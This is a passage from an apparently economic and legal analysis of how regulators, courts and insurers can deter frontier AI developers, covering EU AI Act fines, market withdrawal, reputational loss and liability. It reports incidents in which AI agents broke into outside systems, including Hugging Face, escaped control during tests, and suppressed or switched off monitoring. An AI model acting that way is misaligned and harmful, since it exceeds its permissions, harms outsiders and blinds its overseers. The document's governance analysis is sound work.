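Developers can also threaten to leave the EU themselves. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI would try to comply with the AI Act, then still a draft, but would "cease operating" in the EU if it could not. Two days later he wrote that the company had no plans to leave. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next multimodal model in the EU, and blamed unpredictable regulation there.

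A company that can easily do without the EU has little to fear from having its model withdrawn there. But the hypothetical developer would lose €267 million of profit a month by leaving the EU, compared with €133 million by delaying its new model worldwide for a month. Leaving to avoid a month of tests would therefore be irrational, though the developer might leave if it expected such demands with every model. A threat to hold back one new product, as Meta did, is easier to believe because it costs less to carry out than a threat to leave.

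### Models that nobody can call back

The Commission can ask a developer to recall an open-weight model, but the developer cannot do so because it has no way to delete copies that people have already downloaded and can share. The developer can still remove the files from its own website and ask platforms such as Hugging Face to do the same.

For example, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, a very large model, in July 2026. Sacra reports that American hosting companies such as Fireworks run it on their own computers for customers. If Moonshot stopped offering Kimi K3 in Europe, those customers would hardly be affected. A model of this size needs far more memory than an ordinary computer has, so the Commission could make it harder to use by persuading the main hosts to drop it. But Article 93 applies to the provider of a model, and a company that only hosts someone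 else's model is not usually its provider.

EU legislators have recognised the problem in a narrower setting. The ban on AI systems that make intimate images without consent requires providers to correct misuse, but Recital 12 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) limits this to reasonable measures and names open-source release as a factor to consider. The limit makes sense because developers cannot comply with an impossible order, but it also means that a developer gives up much of its ability to fix a mistake once it publishes the weights.

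A developer that earns little from a model directly, and publishes its weights mainly to attract users or talent, loses little if it has to stop offering the model. The threat of withdrawal is therefore a weak punishment, and withdrawal does little to limit the damage. For these models, the Commission has to rely on tests before release and on fines, and possibly on an urgent order if it learns of a likely breach before the weights are public.

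### Withdrawal compared with a fine

The table compares the two for the hypothetical developer, with a maximum fine of €300 million.

| | Fine | Withdrawal from the EU market |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | probably years | possibly days or weeks with an urgent order |
| Cost to the developer | up to €300 million, once | €27 million a month for the newest model, up to €267 million for all models |
| If the Commission is wrong | a court can return the money | lost customers may never return, and users suffer too |
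| Likelihood of use | moderate for a serious breach | low, except in an emergency or after repeated refusals |

Wrongly taking a model off the market is harder to put right than wrongly imposing a fine. When a court annuls a fine, the Commission repays it with interest. A company that wrongly lost access to a market has to sue for damages and prove a sufficiently serious breach of EU law. The delivery company UPS sued for about €1.7 billion after a court annulled the Commission's decision to block its takeover of a rival, TNT, but the General Court rejected the claim in 2022. Because a mistake could do lasting damage, officials will want stronger evidence before they act, and gathering it takes time.

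Even a small chance of withdrawal can add to deterrence. If the hypothetical developer saw a 5% chance of losing its whole EU business for three months, the expected cost would be €40 million, more than the €23 million it expects to pay in fines for a thin risk assessment. If the withdrawal covered only its newest model, the expected cost would be €4 million. The smaller figure is more realistic because the Commission would probably choose the narrower measure.

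Withdrawal also removes little of the profit from launching early. Suppose the developer gains €133 million worldwide by skipping a month of tests, and the Commission takes the new model off the EU market after a week. The developer loses about €20 million over the remaining three weeks but keeps the profit from the rest of the world, where the untested model remains on sale.

A restriction works better against a developer that refuses to let the Commission test its model. The Commission can reasonably argue that nobody should sell a model with systemic risk in the EU while denying the regulator access to it. The developer loses money every month that it refuses, and can stop the loss by granting access. That gives the Commission a partial substitute for the periodic penalty payments that Article 101 seems to lack. A mistaken restriction also does fairly little harm, because if the model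 turns out to be harmless, the Commission can let it back on the market as soon as the tests are finished.

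## What a breach costs in reputation

A breach can cost a developer money even if the Commission imposes a small fine and leaves the model on sale. Customers may move to a rival, investors may pay less for shares, engineers may turn down job offers, and insurers may charge more. No law caps these losses, and they can begin as soon as the news comes out, years before a fine.

### How economists measure it

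The usual method relies on share prices. Researchers measure how far a company's value falls when its misconduct becomes public, leave out the part that matches the movement of the whole market, and subtract the direct costs:

reputational loss = fall in market value − fine − compensation and other direct costs

Suppose a company worth €10 billion loses an extra 3% of its value on the day a regulator fines it €40 million and orders it to pay €20 million in compensation. Its reputational loss is the €300 million fall in value minus the €60 million it must pay, which is €240 million. Investors expect it to lose that much because customers, suppliers and lenders will trust it less.

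The method treats any cost that researchers forget to subtract as reputational damage. They can easily miss the profit that a company loses when it ends the illegal conduct. Aguzzoni, Langus and Motta thought this lost profit explained most of the fall in companies' market value in EU competition cases.

Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied 585 companies that US authorities pursued for false accounts between 1978 and 2002. On average, the companies lost 38% of their market value when the news came out. About a quarter of that loss corrected a share price that the false accounts had inflated, and 9% of the loss reflected fines and lawsuits. They attributed the remaining two-thirds, about a quarter of the company's value, to lost reputation. This was more than 7.5 times the legal penalties. Companies lost more if they relied heavily on implicit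 contracts, meaning promises that customers or suppliers cannot enforce in court.

In the United States, news of a case often comes out in stages over several years, which makes the total loss hard to measure. Armour and colleagues avoided this problem by studying Britain, where regulators at the time announced a case only once, together with the penalty. Of 341 cases, 40 remained after they removed unlisted companies, leaked cases and cases where other news could have moved the share price. The reputational loss was on average nearly nine times the fine. It did not depend on the size of the fine and was smaller for larger companies. They also tested and rejected the explanation that companies were simply losing profit from the forbidden activity. There was no reputational loss in the cases where companies had harmed outsiders, which included lapses over money laundering.

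Environmental offences also harm outsiders. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that polluters lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties, which leaves little or no loss to attribute to reputation. The sample covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, 148 of them with documented fines, according to a summary by the investment firm Mirova. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the analysis with the old data and with newer cases, and again found no significant reputational loss on average.

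Research on data breaches has found similar effects. *Risk Management, Firm Reputation, and the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms* (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, 2021) found that companies lost about 1% of their value when attackers took customers' financial information, while other attacks had no significant effect. *The Impact of GDPR Infringement Fines on the Market Value of Firms* (Ford, Al-Nemrat and colleagues, 2023) also found an average fall of about 1% after privacy fines, and the loss was usually far larger than the fine. That study covered only 25 announcements, so the average is quite uncertain.

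Companies seem to lose a lot of reputation when they wrong their customers or investors, and little or none when they harm other people. This makes sense, because a polluter's customers, for example, still get the same product.

### Who suffers from an AI safety breach

The AI Act's main safety duties concern systemic risks, which fall largely on people who have no dealings with the developer. The victims of a biological attack, for example, need not have bought anything from the company whose model helped the attacker. A thin risk assessment is like pollution in that it mainly endangers outsiders, so a developer should not expect to lose much reputation over it. In a column for VoxEU, an economics research website, Armour, Mayer and Polo concluded that regulators should impose much larger penalties when a company has harmed outsiders. The AI Act sets the same 3% ceiling on fines regardless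 of who is harmed.

The comparison with pollution is weaker when the product itself causes the damage. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that four of its models got into outside systems during cybersecurity tests (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). In one case a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and accessed a person's private information. The victim was an outsider, but a bank that lets Anthropic's agents work inside its network would want to know whether they could do the same there.

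The table applies the pattern from the studies to four kinds of breach. The last column is a judgement, since nobody has measured these losses.

| Breach | Who suffers | What an official finding would reveal | Likely loss of reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor security exposes customers' data | customers | whether the company was negligent | large |
| An agent attacks an outside organisation | strangers, though customers may fear the same | whether the company was negligent | moderate |
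| A thin risk assessment | the general public | almost everything | small |
| Misleading answers to the Commission | the regulator | that the company's statements are unreliable | small, unless it also misled investors or customers |

### Customers

Sales figures show no obvious damage from the summer's incidents. OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly 50% in the third quarter, when its agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic's growth slowed, but Mowshowitz mainly blames its weaker models, which have little to do with safety. Users disliked several versions of Opus, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Customers' concerns about data retention involve trust, but only in how Anthropic handled their data.

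We don't know how fast either company would have grown without the incidents. Large businesses may also take longer than a quarter to change suppliers, although Mills notes that Anthropic's customers can reduce their usage fairly quickly. Anthropic gets much of its revenue from a small number of customers, including SpaceX and Microsoft (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Losing one of them could cost Anthropic more than any fine the Commission can impose.

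If the hypothetical developer lost customers worth 1% of its sales for a year after a finding of breach, its profit would fall by €160 million. At the 30% chance of discovery and proof assumed for a thin risk assessment, the expected loss is €48 million, compared with an expected fine of €30 million before discounting for delay. But the studies of pollution suggest that customers might not leave at all over that kind of breach.

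A reputation for caution can also reduce a developer's sales. Anthropic lost a large customer in February 2026, when President Trump directed federal agencies to stop using its technology after it refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company told investors its dispute with the Pentagon could do "significant reputational harm" and lead other customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company also warned that its public positions on safety could lead to political backlash or selective enforcement.

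### Investors

Investors were eager to buy Anthropic's shares less than four months after it disclosed its incidents. The company had planned to charge $70 to $78 a share but set the price at $83, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). CBS News reported that the offering initially raised a record $81.3 billion. The shares closed their first day 17% above the offering price, even though US share indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). OpenAI also raised $11 billion that month.

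Investors had ample warning of the risks. By Mills's account, the risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's when it went public. Anthropic might still have got a higher price without the incidents. The standard method cannot show whether it would have, because Anthropic's shares did not trade until November and OpenAI is still private.

If the Commission opens proceedings against Anthropic, economists may struggle to detect a reaction in the share price. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% in a single day in November, so a fall of 1% would be easy to miss. Yet 1% of the company's $1.5 trillion market value is $15 billion, more than a hundred times its maximum fine of $138 million. A reputational loss too small to detect could therefore cost shareholders far more than the fine.

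### Staff

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic replied that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, citing its tests for dangerous capabilities and its policy on when to slow development (City AM, *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*). By early October David Robinson had also left OpenAI, where he had led the writing of its safety reports, and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

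These departures show that some specialists will give up valuable jobs over safety, but two resignations are very little evidence of whether either company has trouble hiring. Neither resignation followed an official finding of breach. Losing staff puts a developer at a competitive disadvantage only if its rivals keep theirs. Coxon thought that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, so a researcher who agreed would have no reason to leave one for the other.

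Losing staff may not make a company more careful. That October, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded employees to leave the frontier developers. If many did, the developers would lose the people most likely to object to a careless launch or report it to the Commission. But those who left could speak more freely, and a company that struggled to replace them might become more careful in order to attract others.

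### Insurers

Insurers could in principle punish careless developers by raising premiums or refusing cover. Car insurers do this with bad drivers, but they have millions of accidents to learn from. Nobody has enough experience of frontier AI to estimate how much a better risk assessment reduces expected claims.

Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic incident could cause losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). The Financial Times had already reported in 2025 that several insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from ordinary business policies. If insurers refuse to cover a risk for any developer, a careful developer gets no better terms than a careless one. There is no public evidence that the incidents raised either company's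 premiums.

### When a rival causes the damage

A developer can also suffer for someone else's mistake. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could cause "broad reputational damage to the AI industry", public backlash and sweeping regulation, even if its own models did no harm (quoted by Ortutay).

Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2019) found in *Firms and Collective Reputation* that Volkswagen's emissions scandal also reduced American sales of BMW and Mercedes-Benz. When buyers blame a whole group, the company that broke the rules bears only part of the damage, so it has less reason to comply. A fine, by contrast, falls on the company responsible. But shared blame also gives the other companies a reason to support strict enforcement against a careless rival, and perhaps to tell the Commission what they know.

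Chakravorti (2026) complained in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the filing covers dangers to shareholders at length but hardly mentions dangers to everyone else. The complaint is a little unfair to Anthropic, because a prospectus exists to inform investors. But it illustrates the limits of reputation as a deterrent, since harm to the public enters a company's accounts only if it eventually costs the company money.

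### What an official finding would add

The nine-fold loss in the British study is a poor guide to the present cases against OpenAI and Anthropic, because Armour and colleagues removed 28 cases in which the information had become public before the regulator announced its decision. The break-ins have been public knowledge since July, so an EU decision that merely confirmed them should move opinion much less.

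The Commission could still reveal how the incidents happened. Mills reports that Anthropic found no evidence that its models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. Customers have to take the company's word for this, but the Commission can demand internal documents and test the models. If it found that managers had ignored warnings, customers would have good reason to think less of the company. If it confirmed Anthropic's account, the investigation could improve the company's reputation.

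A finding that a developer's risk assessment was thin would be almost entirely new information, because outsiders rarely see how a developer tested its model. But customers have less reason to care about this breach than about any other. The Commission can damage a company's reputation most by finding that the company misled people it does business with. If a developer told investors that it used certain safeguards, and the Commission discovered that it did not, the breach would look less like pollution and more like false accounting, for which Karpoff, Lee and Martin found very large losses.

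Reputational damage could also come much earlier than the fine, because the Commission usually announces when it opens a case and investors sell before the decision. This early damage also hurts companies that turn out to have done nothing wrong.

### Can a better model make up for carelessness?

Many customers may just want the most capable model. Anthropic acknowledged in a draft prospectus that the returns on its safety spending were unclear and that it had to keep releasing models to stay competitive, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). Mowshowitz's explanation for Anthropic's weaker third quarter fits this view, as does OpenAI's growth after the more notorious of the two incidents.

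A safety failure can even show buyers how capable a model is. An agent that escapes from a test and breaks into a well-defended company is alarming, but it is also clearly good at hacking, and a security firm might want to buy it. The State of AI, a website, argued before the prospectus came out that Anthropic's warnings about extinction had helped its business by setting it apart from rivals. On this view, buyers find it hard to separate a model's danger from its quality, so bad news about its behaviour may do its developer little harm.

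Buyers differ in how much they value safety, however. Ortutay notes that Anthropic courts business customers by emphasising safety, which suggests that they care about it. A hospital or bank may accept a slightly weaker model from a supplier it trusts. A careless developer can probably keep its customers most easily while its model is clearly ahead. Once a rival offers a comparable model, customers who stayed only for the quality can leave.

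## When the harm could exceed anything a developer can pay

Fines, market withdrawal and lost customers all deter a developer by costing it money, and no company can lose more than it has. That limit hardly matters for a missing document or a late incident report, but the largest systemic risks, such as an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over AI, could cause damage many times greater than what the developer is worth.

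### The judgment-proof problem

A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay for the harm it causes. The economist Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) how this weakens deterrence. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that costs $100,000 as if it cost $30,000, because that is the most they can lose.

The gap could be much wider in frontier AI. Suppose a company worth €100 billion runs a 1% risk of causing a disaster that costs €10 trillion:

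- expected harm to everyone else: 1% × €10 trillion = €100 billion
- the most it can expect to pay: 1% × €100 billion = €1 billion

The company therefore bears at most a hundredth of the risk it creates. In Shavell's model, the best level of care for society is the c that minimises c + p(c) × H, where p(c) is the chance of an accident at that level of care and H is the harm. A risk-neutral company whose assets A are smaller than H minimises c + p(c) × A instead.

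The company will then take too little care. If extra tests cost €60 million and lower the risk of disaster from 1% to 0.95%, they reduce the expected harm to other people by €5 billion but the company's expected payment by only €50 million, so it skips them. The company may also take on projects that it should drop. A project that earns it €20 billion is profitable if the expected payment is €1 billion, even though the expected harm is €100 billion.

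Some developers are worth far more than €100 billion. Anthropic is valued at $1.5 trillion, but that valuation rests mostly on future profits, which a disaster could wipe out. Victims could probably collect an amount closer to the roughly $249 billion it holds in cash, and they would have to share that with its other creditors.

If a disaster killed most people or destroyed governments, no court could order the developer to pay. Its shareholders would lose everything whether or not anyone sued, so the prospect of a lawsuit would not make them more careful.

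### Rules before the event or payment after it

A government can make companies pay for harm after they cause it, or it can set safety rules and enforce them beforehand. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell compared the two and found that the better choice depends on four things:

- whether the company or the regulator knows more about the risk
- whether the company could pay for the harm
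- whether victims would actually sue
- how much each system costs to run

For frontier AI, only developers' greater knowledge clearly favours making them pay after harm occurs. They know their models far better than a unit of about 40 people in Brussels does, and a company that has to pay for harm can choose its own precautions. But no developer could pay for the largest harms, and victims of a biological attack might never learn which model helped the attacker. Constantly inspecting every company usually costs more than holding a trial after the occasional accident, but there are so few frontier developers that supervising them costs little compared with the harm that could occur.

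Shavell concluded in a 1983 working paper that the law should directly constrain, in important ways, activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment. But regulators also make mistakes because they lack information. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984) therefore finds that using both liability and regulation is generally best.

### Why a small fine could still be enough

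The AI Act's fines enforce safety rules, so the Commission can fine a developer for neglecting a safety duty before anyone has been hurt. To deter the company from skipping the tests, the expected fine only has to exceed the €60 million it saves by doing so, not the harm that could result.

Shavell's 1986 model supports this reply. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it was careless. The €60 million tests save the company €50 million under strict liability, as before, but the full €1 billion under a negligence rule, because a company that has taken proper care owes nothing. So it will run the tests even though it could pay for only 1% of the harm. A fine for breaching a duty creates the same kind of jump in costs between complying and not complying.

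So the judgment-proof problem does not by itself make turnover-based fines ineffective, but a fine for breaching a duty helps only if the duty is the right one. In the example, a company that runs every required test still leaves a 0.95% risk of disaster, or €95 billion of expected harm, and no fine gives it a reason to reduce that risk. Shavell raised the same objection to safety rules in general: a company that follows them doesn't pay for the harm it may still cause, so it has too strong an incentive to continue a dangerous activity. This is a serious weakness in the AI Act, because Article 55 sets no numerical limit on the remaining risk and the code of practice lets each developer set its own.

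The Commission also has to notice the breach, and some failures may be hidden even from the developer. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI disclosed in October that AI agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. A regulator that relies on the developer's records will not see failures that the developer's monitoring didn't catch.

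The reply fails completely for a developer that expects to win the whole market. Suppose it believes that the first company to automate AI research will earn profits worth €5 trillion, and that skipping a month of tests makes it one percentage point more likely to be first. The breach is then worth €50 billion to it. Even if the developer were certain to pay the maximum fine of €300 million, the fine would exceed the gain only if skipping the tests raised its chance of being first by less than 0.006 percentage points. Basing the ceiling on the winner's later turnover would not help much either. If its sales reached €1 trillion a year, the maximum fine would be €30 billion, which is still less than the gain.

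The developer may well be wrong about the prize. Rivals have so far caught up with each new leader within months, and a company that automates research first might not stay ahead any longer than that. But the developer's own beliefs determine whether a fine deters it.

### Motives that money does not reach

Some developers want to lead because they think a less careful rival would lead otherwise. Hashim (2026) describes one version of this reasoning in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. Anthropic has argued for years that leading in AI gives it a place in policy discussions in Washington, where it can press for policies that match the danger.

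Imagine a developer that thinks a catastrophe is one percentage point less likely if it leads than if its rival does. A month of tests would make its own model safer and lower the risk by 0.02 points. But the delay would also make the rival 5 percentage points more likely to take the lead, which adds

5% × 1 percentage point = 0.05 percentage points

The developer believes it makes the world safer by skipping the tests, so it may consider the fine worth paying. A larger fine would deter it mainly by leaving it less money to compete with. If the rival also has to wait, however, the developer keeps its lead and the tests are worth running. This developer will therefore care less about the size of its own fine than about whether the Commission enforces the same duty against everyone else.

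This reasoning is also very convenient for the companies, since each judges for itself who is careful, and two rivals can both believe that the other is the dangerous one. The Commission would be unwise to accept the reasoning as an excuse.

Other people in the industry fear the catastrophe itself, which could kill them and their families. No fine can match that threat. Their fear may lead them to take precautions that the law does not require and to support rules that bind all companies. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman recently called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future", according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

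But executives who fear for their own lives are considering only a tiny part of the harm. A founder might accept a 1% risk of death for a good chance of curing major diseases or becoming enormously rich, as some mountaineers do to reach a summit. The founder would be imposing that same risk on billions of people who had no say. Fear also doesn't restrain executives who think the danger is imaginary. Fines are most useful against them, because they will comply only if breaking the rules costs them money.

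### Damages for near misses

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed a way to make developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* starts from the premise that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters so large that nobody could compensate the victims (the judgment-proof problem). When a developer causes a smaller harm that it can pay for, and the same conduct could have led to a catastrophe, Weil wants courts to add punitive damages for the larger risk.

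Suppose a developer's careless containment of its agents creates a 0.01% chance of a €10 trillion disaster, or €1 billion of expected harm. It also creates a 10% chance of a minor accident that costs €10 million. To make the developer bear the €1 billion on average, a court would have to add €10 billion in punitive damages whenever the minor accident happens:

10% × €10 billion = €1 billion

A company worth €100 billion could pay that, though it could never pay for the disaster.

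Weil also argues for strict liability, under which a developer would pay for any injury its AI causes, even after taking reasonable precautions. *Your AI Breaks It?*, a magazine article by Weil, compares frontier AI with blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, which the law treats this way. According to Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, American law is inadequate because victims have to prove negligence and courts can award punitive damages only in limited circumstances. The punitive damages in the example are a thousand times the actual loss, but the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional.

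The main objection is that developers might prevent minor accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil concedes this in a discussion of the same piece and answers that the damages should depend heavily on how closely the two risks are linked. Better containment of agents would reduce both risks. But a developer that only disconnected its test computers from other companies' systems might avoid embarrassing break-ins while its agents remained just as prone to attack.

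A judge would find it very hard to measure that link, since specialists disagree about it. The estimate of the catastrophic risk is just as uncertain. The right award would be €1 billion if the true chance in the example were 0.001%, and €100 billion, everything the company has, if it were 0.1%.

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung regard lawsuits as a "gap-filler" until there is proper regulation. Weil disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), arguing that liability directly addresses the core problem of frontier AI. The gap-filler view seems safer for the very largest risks because the damages would be so hard to calculate, while liability can do more for harms that a developer could pay for.

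### California's case against OpenAI

The break-in at Hugging Face was close to the kind of near miss Weil has in mind. About 700 OpenAI agents attacked the platform for roughly two and a half days, but Hugging Face found that they had accessed only five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the incident on 16 November 2026. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames poor security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety, in breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law. In its complaint, the state alleges that agents escaped the company's control during tests more than 80 times, and that OpenAI admitted this to investigators but told the public about only 27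 of these incidents. OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the reports and stronger safeguards it has produced since July.

Bonta also claims that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, meaning that it interferes with rights a whole community shares. The claim rests partly on the danger to critical infrastructure and the public, so it covers harm that has not yet happened. A court that accepts it could order OpenAI to change how it develops and tests models without estimating the cost of the catastrophe OpenAI might otherwise cause.

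The penalties may be tiny. California is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. The court would have to find 78,400 violations by each defendant for the total to reach $392 million, the most the European Commission could fine OpenAI in December 2026. A count that high is possible because Californian courts can count every misleading message separately. In 2022 an appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants.

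California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. In principle, this would do what a gain-based fine should do, without a percentage cap. But OpenAI is losing money overall, and a court would struggle to work out how much it earned by monitoring a cybersecurity test badly. The orders to change its practices would probably have more effect than either payment, especially since defying them risks further penalties for contempt.

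### Compulsory insurance

A law could require developers to insure against the harm they might cause, so that they pay for the risk through yearly premiums whether or not a disaster happens. Shavell analysed this remedy in 1986, and Weil now combines it with strict liability and punitive damages. In a talk at Harvard College (2026), Weil proposed insurance requirements that grow with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities.

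For the start-up with €2 billion of capital, a month of tests costs €60 million, four times its maximum fine. Suppose the law requires €20 billion of insurance, and the insurer sees a 1% chance each year of having to pay it all. A fair annual premium is then €200 million. If the tests halve the risk, the insurer can charge €100 million less. That is more than the tests cost, so the start-up saves money by waiting for them.

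This works only if the insurer can tell whether the tests are any good. Shavell gives the example of an electricity company with $200 million that has to buy $1 billion of cover for a nuclear power plant. If the insurer cannot see how well the company trains its operators, the company may train them less than it would without insurance, because its own $200 million is no longer at risk. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (2005) reaches the same conclusion with a later model. This is a real danger in frontier AI, where insurers have little experience.

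Insurance cannot cover the whole shortfall either. Full cover for a 1% risk of a €10 trillion disaster would cost €100 billion, the entire value of the company in the first example. The claim would also exceed the premiums insurers worldwide collect in a year. For a rich developer, a smaller policy could even be harmful. Anthropic could pay €20 billion from its own cash, so a €20 billion policy would add nothing to the money available for victims. It would also remove Anthropic's financial stake in avoiding the damage, unless Anthropic still had to pay a large part of the claim itself.

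A simpler rule would let companies develop frontier models only if they have enough assets to pay for the harm they could cause. Shavell objects that this shuts out companies that could easily pay for the average harm but not for a rare accident. For frontier AI, an asset minimum high enough to cover the worst disasters would shut out every developer.

### Fines paid in shares

In *No Soul to Damn*, Coffee proposed another way to fine a company more than it has in cash. Instead of paying money, a convicted company would issue new shares to a public fund for crime victims. A young developer with few sales could pay a heavy fine this way without running out of money, because investors value shares by the profits they expect. Coffee thought this would also spare workers and customers, since the company would have as much to spend on wages and products as before.

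At the offering price, a fine of 1% of Anthropic's value would be about 180 million shares worth $15 billion. For Safe Superintelligence, which has almost no sales, the same fine would be $320 million at its April 2025 valuation.

Coffee also expected share fines to influence managers directly. The fines would reduce the value of the managers' own shares and options, and the fund could sell its block of shares to someone who wanted to take over the company and replace its managers. The threat of a takeover would be weaker at a developer whose founders control most of the votes.

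The main objection is that the cost still falls on shareholders who may have known nothing about the breach. The public would also become part-owner of a company that its own government supervises, and might profit if that government enforced the rules leniently. The fund could avoid this by selling its shares quickly. Choosing the right number of shares would be hard when the company is private, for the same reasons that valuation is an awkward basis for a cash fine.

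A fine paid in shares can take more of a company's value than a cash fine, but it cannot take more than the whole company. It would have to be imposed before a disaster, as a penalty for breaching a duty, because the shares might be worthless afterwards. Article 101 of the AI Act does not provide for such a fine.

### Personal liability of executives

The threat of prison does not depend on a person's assets, so Shavell lists criminal liability among the remedies for people who would be careless if only their money were at stake. The threat could also influence an executive who expects to win the whole market, because winning would be less attractive to someone in prison.

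Some American politicians want to hold individuals responsible. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally in June 2026, seeking penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Florida Attorney General's office accuses Altman of reckless and wilful conduct as founder and chief executive. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* reports that the state had also opened a criminal investigation into the company in April. The lawsuit and the investigation both concern harm that individual users allegedly suffered or caused with ChatGPT's help, not catastrophic risk.

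A Senate bill from Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, relates more closely to the summer's incidents. It would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

Civil claims against executives don't solve the judgment-proof problem, because even a billionaire has less money than a large company. Criminal liability would be hard to prove, because dozens of people may contribute to one risk assessment and a prosecutor would have to show which of them was at fault. Staff might also stop putting their worries in writing if their memos could help convict a colleague, and the Commission depends on such documents. Careful people might avoid the job, leaving it to those who worry less. An executive who believes that a rival would destroy the world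 may risk prison too, but probably far fewer people would risk prison than would risk their shareholders' money.

### Approval before release

Under a licensing system, a developer may not release a model until the government approves it. Licensing does not rely on the developer's ability to pay. It also makes breaches much easier to see, because a release without a licence is visible to everyone, while a regulator may never discover that a risk assessment was thin. The developer also has to show that the model is safe enough, whereas under the AI Act the Commission has to prove that the developer broke a rule.

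Licensing still needs a penalty for developers that ignore it. A €300 million fine for releasing a model without permission would not stop a developer that expects to gain €5 trillion. The government would have to be able to shut the model down, and a shutdown order would face the same difficulties as market withdrawal. Licensing for public release also would not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research.

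The main objection is that officials may not know which models are safe. Shavell argues generally that safety rules are only as good as the regulator's ability to devise them. Officials who misjudge a model may give the public false confidence in a dangerous one or keep a harmless, useful one off the market. Small companies may also find it harder than large ones to pay for a long approval process.

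#### The bills in Congress

*Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House would rather rely on lawsuits than on new rules, but that experts doubt American law covers an agent that acts on its own. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects disputes over who has to pay. Even if liability were clear, relying only on lawsuits would not address the judgment-proof problem.

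Members of Congress have proposed several bills that would add approval, liability or both. None was law in early December 2026.

| Bill | Main sponsors | Approval or liability terms |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer | government evaluators inside companies, power to block models, liability for unintended actions against third parties |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff | government approval before a model's release |
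| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Trahan | power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |
| CLAIM Act (draft) | Trahan | easier for third parties to sue developers |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Hawley and Murphy | criminal and civil liability for hacking by agents |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills that create a regulator. Under it, government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before release, which would close the gap left by licences that cover only release. MONITOR and FRONTIER would leave the testing to independent organisations.

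The SAFE AI Act would also provide for civil penalties, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). The act's liability rule would help a company in Hugging Face's position, which presumably would not have to show that the developer wanted the attack. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the CLAIM Act draft has a similar purpose. Both proposals would work best for harms the developer can pay for, though either might also make the developer more careful about larger harms with the same cause.

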